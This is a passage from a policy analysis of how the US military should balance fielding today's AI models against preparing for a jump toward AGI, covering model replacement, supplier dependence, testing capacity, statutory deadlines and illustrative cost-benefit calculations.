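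Clean data remains useful after a model is replaced. An army that has ten years of maintenance records in one format, and owns the right to use them, can use them with whichever model is best that year. It can also check the model's predictions against actual breakdowns. Buyers who learn to secure those rights in one contract can do it again in the next, which is one reason GAO urged agencies in April to collect lessons from their AI purchases.

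The Pentagon also needs people who know how models fail, and it may not know who they are. GAO recommended that the Pentagon finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and lists the recommendation as open. Hiring in an emergency would be slow, because a new engineer usually waits most of a year for a security clearance.

Finally, a standing test team can examine each new model with methods it developed for the last one. The Pentagon has been cutting this kind of capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods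 to general-purpose models that change every few months.

### Taking up a successor in weeks

Suppose a division's intelligence section uses a frontier model to summarise captured documents on a classified network. Its staff have kept 200 old documents with summaries that experts have checked. When the developer releases a successor, the section tests it on all 200 in an afternoon. The new model makes serious mistakes in 10 documents, compared with 20 for the old one. But the old model got eight of those 10 right, so the staff must learn to look for different mistakes. They spend a week on that, run both models on live work for a fortnight, and switch over in the fourth week.

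A section with no frontier model would still need computers, cleared staff, a set of test documents and security approval. Even if it arranged the rest while waiting for approval, it would start using a successor model 12 to 18 months later than a section that already used a frontier model. If the successor were much more capable, the section with experience would know the new model's strengths and flaws about a year before the other had used it.

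The nearest real test is the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but rebuilding work around the new model takes much longer. The heaviest users would have the most to relearn. Kahn, who wrote *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* with Horowitz, told the magazine that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". She worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

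On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. The BBC found that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre, 2026). So Maven, the system with the most practice at using a frontier model, seems to have been among the first to replace one. This supports the four-week example only weakly, since Michael gave no exact date and Maven also had priority because of the war. But changing supplier is harder than moving to the same supplier's next model.

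### Depending on one supplier

Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, even leaving aside the dispute with Anthropic. A supplier on good terms with the military can also fall behind its competitors. Since 31 August, staff have been able to use ChatGPT and Grok as well as Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Officials had promised the extra models in December 2025, so adding them took almost nine months.

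Having several models protects the Pentagon if it loses one of them, but not if it loses the platform they run on. All of Maven's users depend on Palantir. If a security flaw forced Maven offline, switching from ChatGPT to Grok would not help. The Pentagon could reduce this risk with a contract that lets it move its data, saved tests and connections to other software to a rival platform.

The Pentagon has also blacklisted one supplier, Anthropic, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier a district judge had called the Pentagon's actions against the company "illegal and baseless", but Michael says the Pentagon had used two different laws. Anthropic makes Mythos, the model whose cyber abilities alarmed several departments in the spring. If the next jump in capability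 also comes from Anthropic, the military may have no contract for the new model and no recent practice with its predecessors.

### Reorganising around a passing generation of models

A military can also become less ready by rebuilding itself around AI that will soon be out of date. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) argues that the US military should use AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, but should not yet redesign its units and doctrine around it. Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, is now a vice president of ARI, the advocacy group that worked on the law creating the AI Futures Steering Committee.

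Plummer's main example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. The Army expected tactical nuclear weapons to decide the next war, so it replaced its regiments with battle groups that could spread out and survive a nuclear attack. Those weapons proved politically unusable. The battle groups were too small for prolonged fighting, and their command posts were too scattered to direct them well. He says the change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for its actual missions. In the early 2000s the Army began another reorganisation, this time for Future Combat Systems, a set of automated and unmanned vehicles. The technology never matured, and the cancelled programme cost tens of billions of dollars.

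Plummer also argues that AI is too brittle for such a change. In one test, marines hiding inside a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon, and its sensors did not detect them. This argument weakens as models improve, and within three months of his article US commanders were using AI to help choose targets in Iran. However, rapid improvement strengthens another of his arguments, because an organisation designed for this year's models will be out of date sooner.

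His historical examples are all disappointments, but navies gained most from aircraft carriers, and factory owners from electric motors, when they reorganised around them. If AI is similar, a military that never reorganises will miss most of the benefit.

Staff cuts made possible by AI are easier to reverse in one brigade than across an army. If a model let a brigade do its intelligence work with eight people instead of 20, an army that tried this in one brigade and regretted it would have 12 posts to refill. If it had made the change in 30 brigades, it would have 360 to refill, and many of the people who held them would have left. Plummer wants small experiments, partly so that officers can work out what doctrine a stronger AI would require. He also wants Congress to create a multi-year fund to replace old computer systems, some of which run on mainframes from the 1970s. Replacing them would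 help with both today's models and their successors.

### Losing old skills and fallback systems

Replacing older data systems with Maven saves money and spares staff from copying information by hand. But if officers serve three-year tours in a headquarters and nobody practises working without Maven, after three years nobody there will have done the headquarters' work without it.

Those skills would matter most just after a capability jump, when commanders might have to disconnect a network because an enemy's AI had found a way into it, or switch off their own model while testers worked out why it was behaving strangely. Practising without Maven for one day a month would take about 5 percent of the working year and would probably be much cheaper than keeping all the old software running.

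Skills can fade even while people remain in charge. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the crews learned to trust the system because the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and that the crews had no way to question it when its assumptions failed. The Patriot was a mature weapon with one use, whereas a frontier model has many uses and its supplier may change it several times a year.

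### Skipping safeguards for speed

The "old system" in the title of Kane and Chaudhry's article refers to the Pentagon's rules on testing, contracting and hiring. In a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any of these rules not set by statute, and told its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Hegseth openly accepted the extra risk in the same strategy. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old rules deserved to go, but they object that the Pentagon has removed them without building replacements, and that waiving rules does not supply engineers, data centres or tests.

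Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approval but not capability testing. Security approval, known as an authority to operate, depends on whether software would endanger the network that hosts it. They would make provisional approval the default for models that change often, and keep monitoring those models afterwards. Capability testing checks whether a model does what its supplier promises. They want independent testers to test every new version, including by trying to trick it, and to measure how carefully people working at wartime speed check its answers.

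The Pentagon now relies mostly on suppliers' own benchmarks to judge how well AI systems perform. In evaluations in 2024, Maven identified 60 percent of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84 percent. Nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed.

Chaudhry works on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, so one would expect him to favour more testing. He and Kane also make a practical case for it that should appeal to supporters of fielding, because commanders avoid tools they don't trust. Their argument applies even more strongly when models become much more capable. If officers get used to approving a model's recommendations after a glance, they will give even less scrutiny to a stronger model that makes ten times as many recommendations.

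GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, supports much of this. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Oliverio reported that, as of February, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The Pentagon then had 378 recorded uses of AI. If each employee works 230 days a year, three people could give each use less than two days a year, and ten could give it about six. These figures overstate the division's own workload because the services and agencies do most of the detailed work, though many of them want help.

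The council that coordinates their work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The toolkit may have helped people use AI safely, but this is still a documented case of one kind of AI work displacing another, and AGI preparation was not the cause.

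GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each. In four cases, none of the requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and in three, officials were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to represent all 378. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council clear roles and a meeting schedule and to deal with the staff shortage.

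### The model-assessment framework

Congress has ordered something close to the standing test team that both fielding and preparation need. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework must set performance standards, testing procedures, and requirements for security and documentation. It must also let the Pentagon reuse other agencies' assessments, which could save a lot of time. The team must match its scrutiny to the risk of each use, so a model that chooses targets should get more testing than one that fills in travel forms.

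AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) has the full text, including the deadlines below. The last column assumes that a supplier releases a new model every three months, starting from the law's enactment on 18 December 2025.

| Deadline | Requirement | New models per supplier by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team | 1 |
| 1 January 2027 | Name organisations to lead on each type of AI use | 4 |
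| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework | 5 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | 8 |
| 31 December 2030 | Team closes, with a successor already named | 20 |

The Pentagon missed the first deadline. According to Kane and Chaudhry, by mid-August it had not set up the team or two related bodies that Congress had ordered. The 30-day rule applies in the meantime, so if the Pentagon followed it, staff would have been using a model released on 1 July 2026 by the end of that month. The framework for judging the model would arrive ten months later, and the deadline for assessing it would be seven months after that.

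A slow start would matter less if the team produced tests it could rerun on each new model in a few days. But the law sets one deadline for assessing major systems and no schedule for repeating the assessment when a supplier updates a model. The team could add a schedule, since the framework must cover how long a validation lasts.

Another problem is that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful models may have far fewer. A 40-person cyber unit with early access to a model like Mythos would fall outside the compulsory assessments, although a unit like that might well be the first to see a jump in capability.

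### Which kinds of fielding build readiness?

A rough test of whether a fielding project prepares a military for stronger AI is how much of it would still be useful if a far better model replaced the current one next month. Maven does well because it has brought computing power, connected data and experienced users to classified networks, and the Pentagon has already changed the models inside it. It also carries the largest risks, because many headquarters depend on one company's platform and nobody has published a recent accuracy figure.

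GenAI.mil prepares the military less for stronger AI than one would expect from its 1.5 million users. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, because the official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or build agents with it. A much stronger model behind the same chat window would have the same limits. Access seems uneven, though, since a Pentagon task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. That training prepares the military better than another million accounts would, especially if the sailors also learn to test what their agents do.

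Guided drones by themselves add little to a military's readiness for stronger general-purpose AI. But Ukrainian engineers have to retrain the drones' software whenever Russia changes its decoys or camouflage, and their practice in testing and replacing models every few weeks would carry over to stronger ones. A peacetime army that bought the same drones and stored them would not get that practice.

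Fielding today's AI makes a military less ready for a jump in AI capability when it saves time or money by giving up something the military would need again afterward, such as testers, manual skills or a second supplier. Even if a brigade can change models in four weeks, that does not address some of Mitre's and Beall's concerns, such as the theft of an AI company's model weights.

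## How should effort be divided when no one knows when a jump will come?

The Pentagon has to pay separately for any preparation that fielding existing AI does not provide, and that money could otherwise go to fielding. Officials can decide where the next dollar should go without knowing when a capability jump will come, but they need a rough idea of how likely a jump is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm preparation would prevent.

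### The next dollar

The next dollar should go to preparation if the chance of a jump, multiplied by the loss the dollar would prevent if one came, is greater than the benefit of spending it on fielding existing AI.

In a made-up example, a preparation programme costs $50 million a year. A jump would cost the country $100 billion, and the programme would cut that loss by 1 percent, or $1 billion. If spending the same money on fielding existing AI would return $3 of benefit per dollar, funding the programme means giving up $150 million of benefit, so it is worth funding only if the chance of a jump is above 15 percent. If fielding would return $1.50 per dollar, the benefit given up is $75 million and the break-even chance is 7.5 percent.

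Suppose that 40 percent of the programme's money also helps fielding, perhaps by paying testers who examine both today's models and their successors. Only $30 million of the $50 million comes at the expense of fielding. At $3 per dollar, the programme gives up $90 million, and the break-even chance falls from 15 percent to 9 percent.

How much to spend on preparation depends on the chance of a jump while the work is still useful. If a year's spending produces a response plan that stays useful for five years, a chance of only about 3.2 percent a year gives a 15 percent chance of a jump in that time.

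A country at war can have a much higher break-even chance. Even by the seller's lowest claim, a $41 guidance module gives an average Ukrainian pilot as many extra hits as a second $407 drone would. That return of roughly $10 per dollar raises the break-even chance in the example to 50 percent, so Ukraine has good reason to put fielding first. The Pentagon has been slow to commit its last reconciliation money, so the next dollar it spends on fielding may return much less than the average dollar has.

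The scale of the preparation matters just as much. The AI Futures Steering Committee might cost $3.25 million a year in staff. If it cut the same $100 billion loss by a tenth of a percent, it would break even if the chance of a jump were just under 10 percent. A $20 billion project would give up $60 billion of fielding benefits, at $3 for each dollar spent, so even if a jump were certain, it would have to prevent 60 percent of the loss to break even. Supporters of such a project would reply that the loss could be far more than $100 billion.

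### Why a mixture usually does best

Both preparation and fielding have diminishing returns. The first $50 million of preparation might pay for a response plan and a small monitoring team, and the next $50 million would probably achieve less. Officials who lose $50 million of fielding money can cancel their weakest project, but if they lose another $50 million, they have to cancel a better one.

Suppose the second $50 million of preparation cuts the loss by another 0.5 percent, or $500 million, and takes money from a fielding project that returns $4 per dollar. That spending forgoes $200 million in returns, so it breaks even if the chance of a jump is 40 percent. If a third $50 million cuts the loss by 0.25 percent and displaces a project that returns $5 per dollar, it breaks even only if a jump is certain. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent should fund the first $50 million and stop.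 Funding no preparation makes sense only for someone who is very confident that a jump is unlikely, and funding a lot makes sense only for someone who is very confident that one is coming.

### Choosing without a reliable forecast

Experts' forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives predictions of specific dates its lowest rating for robustness. Language models drafted most of this RAND report under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised the text.

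Robust decision-making is a method for choosing plans that do tolerably well under many different forecasts. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely events are or how actions lead to consequences. Analysts start with a plan, run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. The usual approach is to predict the future first and then pick the best plan for it.

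RAND used the method for a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures. The failures came from a combination of less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. When the agency kept the same early investments but checked supply and demand every five years and adjusted, the failures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of water from wet years reduced them only slightly further, to 25.

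The method can also show when a result depends on one doubtful assumption. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, and two government agencies calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without the programme Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that assuming almost any other level of compensation reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the programme. These are RAND's accounts of its own successes.

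The table applies the same idea to a $150 million budget, using the invented returns above, and shows expected benefits in millions of dollars. The three fielding projects return $3, $4 and $5 per dollar, and officials cut the weakest first.

| Chance of a jump | All fielding | $50m preparation | $100m preparation | All preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 470 | 280 | 35 |
| 10% | 600 | 550 | 400 | 175 |
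| 30% | 600 | 750 | 700 | 525 |
| 60% | 600 | 1,050 | 1,150 | 1,050 |
| Largest shortfall from the best plan | 550 | 130 | 320 | 565 |

Spending $50 million on preparation is the best plan in only one of the four rows, but it is never more than $130 million worse than the best plan. Officials who can't agree on a forecast could reasonably choose it. But the result depends on which forecasts they include. If everyone agreed the chance was below 10 percent, spending everything on fielding would be best.

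### When preparation has to start

Preparation that takes longer than the likely warning time has to start before the warning comes. The Pentagon can need more than two years to accredit a classified computing facility. If it waited for a warning that came six months before a jump, the facility could open more than 18 months after the jump.

However, slow preparation can come too late even if it starts today. Suppose the chance of a first jump is 10 percent in each year. If a project takes three years and then stays useful for five, there is a 27 percent chance that the jump comes before the project is ready, and a 30 percent chance that it comes while the project is useful. A plan that officials could use immediately, and that stayed useful for five years, would have a 41 percent chance of being useful when the jump comes. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest credible timelines,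 many of the investments they discuss would not be ready in time.

Because a jump could come at any time, it makes sense to have some quick measures ready as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that developers have an "anytime" approach to safety that they can put in place if AGI comes soon, alongside basic research that could take many years. For a military, the quick measures might include rules on who may use a very strong model and a rehearsed plan for disconnecting networks.

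The water agency could check its plan every five years because shortages build up slowly, but AI needs much more frequent checks. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers, because AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds without much change in policy. They also argue that security measures should take effect when somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, before the model is on sale. Officials therefore have to arrange testers and access to models beforehand.

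People agree more easily on planning than on when a jump will come. FAS (2026) reports that members of Congress and experts who met in January broadly agreed that more capable AI could threaten national security, even though they considered AGI a contested idea and its timing uncertain.

### Why leaders' time is different

The deputy secretary's time is limited, even if the budget grows. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Hegseth requires the leaders of seven priority AI projects to demonstrate their progress to the deputy secretary every month. A second, larger group of AI projects also has to report monthly. The deputy secretary has to meet with the AI Futures Steering Committee only once a quarter. If each project demonstration takes half an hour and each committee meeting takes two hours, the deputy secretary would spend 42 hours a year on the seven projects and eight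 on the committee.

Those eight hours could still be expensive. If a fielding programme brings $300 million of benefits a year, and an hour of the deputy secretary's attention would prevent a month's delay by settling a dispute, that hour would be worth $25 million. Eight such hours would be worth $200 million, more than the $150 million of fielding benefits lost to the whole preparation programme in the first example. Most hours of a leader's time are worth far less, so the cost depends on what the committee meeting displaces.

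Leaders also can't usefully divide their time into very small pieces. An official who spends ten minutes a week on an unfamiliar subject may learn almost nothing, while a single day-long exercise, which takes about the same time over a year, could settle who has the authority to shut down a model. It therefore makes sense to hold a few long preparation sessions, scheduled so they don't conflict with the reviews that keep deployment projects moving, and to leave routine monitoring to staff.

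### Buy now or wait for a better model?

A commander with money for AI can buy a current tool or wait for a better one. Buying now is worthwhile if the current tool's monthly benefit, multiplied by the number of months before a better one could be in use, exceeds its cost plus the extra cost of switching later.

Suppose a tool would save a headquarters $10,000 of staff time a month, and buying it and training people to use it would cost $90,000. The contract ties the headquarters' data to one model, so switching would cost another $120,000. The tool would take 21 months to save the total of $210,000. If a better model could be in use in 18 months, the commander should wait. A contract that made the model easy to replace might cut the switching cost to $30,000. The tool would then pay for itself in 12 months, so the commander should buy it now.

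The wait for a better model lasts until it can be used, which may be long after its release. If it comes out in six months and security approval takes another 12, the wait is 18 months. By then its developer will probably have released several newer models, so a commander who always waits for the next one will never buy anything. Waiting makes more sense when a purchase is hard to reverse, such as a ship designed around one company's software.

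Hegseth's strategy should make it easier to buy now. Under it, meeting the 30-day deadline for new models is a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Programme managers must also insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to replace a part without the main contractor's help.

The removal of Anthropic's Claude suggests that replacement is possible but harder than these rules imply. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Vincent reported that Emil Michael told reporters Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. But Michael had led the change and was unlikely to call it a failure. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found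 an adequate replacement. But some of the reports they cite for the military's difficulties date from March, when the change had barely begun. A published comparison of the models on the same military tasks would be stronger evidence than either account.

### Kahl and Mitre's five races

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre have worked out a position that combines fielding with preparation. In Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, they argue that the United States is in at least five AI races with China. Kahl and Mitre recommend different measures for each, and these are the main ones:

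| Race | Main measures |
|---|---|
| To innovate, including building AGI | Watch developers at home and in China, supply computing power and energy, protect laboratories from spies |
| To use AI in national security | Evaluate frontier models for both dangers and military uses, develop tools jointly with companies |
| To use AI throughout the economy | Subsidise industrial AI and robots, retrain workers |
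| To supply the world's AI infrastructure | Help finance data centres and cloud access in developing countries |
| To the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid | Rehearse AI crises, share information on incidents with China |

They think the American lead in the first race is narrow and may not be decisive, because victory will depend on who uses AI best. This is close to Horowitz's view, but unlike him, they make crisis rehearsals and monitoring developers central to their plan. Their proposal to evaluate frontier models would serve both purposes.

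Kahl and Mitre don't price or rank these measures, so their plan is little help to an official who can afford only half of it. Two of the races are also largely civilian. Military preparation for AGI might compete with subsidies for factory robots in the federal budget, but they require quite different people.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience to AI accidents and attacks would help in all five races. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $40 billion to accidents and disruption. A rival that starts a year later, gains the same amount and loses only $20 billion will catch up four years after the first country started, then pull ahead. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and a country with a year's lead might use it to stop its rival from catching up. But a country can invest in resilience without forecasting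 who will reach AGI first, and doing so would also limit the damage from today's AI. Frelinger and Mueller's proposed strategy also aims to keep as many long-term options open as possible.

### What the two camps really dispute

The marginal rule treats the chance of a jump as fixed, but preparation could change it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model how the United States and China respond to each other's moves. In the first example, a 15 percent chance of a jump makes the programme's expected benefit $150 million. If the programme alarmed China into speeding up its own work, and this raised the chance of a jump by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by about $1 billion. Preparation that reassured China could be worth just as much. These effects make the case for defensive work stronger than the table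 implies, and they make the rule a poor guide to secret projects that a rival might discover.

The rule also requires a monetary value for harms that are hard to price, such as deaths or permanent loss of control over AI. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other use of money. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending". Anyone who relies on this argument should at least have to show that the spending would reduce the danger.

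The two camps largely agree that fielding existing AI is useful, and neither rules out a small team to prepare for AGI. They disagree more about how likely a jump is soon and whether it could do great harm before armed forces adopted the new technology. Better data may not settle this quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training looking at the same evidence often reach very different conclusions.

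*Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) suggests using calculations like these to find which disagreements change the ranking of the options. If one official puts the chance of a jump at 5 percent and another at 30 percent, they will disagree about funding the $50 million programme when its break-even chance is 15 percent. But if fielding returns $1.50 per dollar and 40 percent of the programme also helps fielding, the break-even chance is 4.5 percent, and both should fund it.

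The assumption that the programme would cut the loss by 1 percent matters just as much. If it would cut the loss by only 0.3 percent, and fielding returns $3 per dollar with no overlap, the break-even chance is 50 percent and both officials should reject the programme. People argue far more about the date of AGI than about this number, which is easier to investigate. The Pentagon could give one of two similar teams a response plan and practice in using it, run the same simulated cyberattack on both, and compare the damage.
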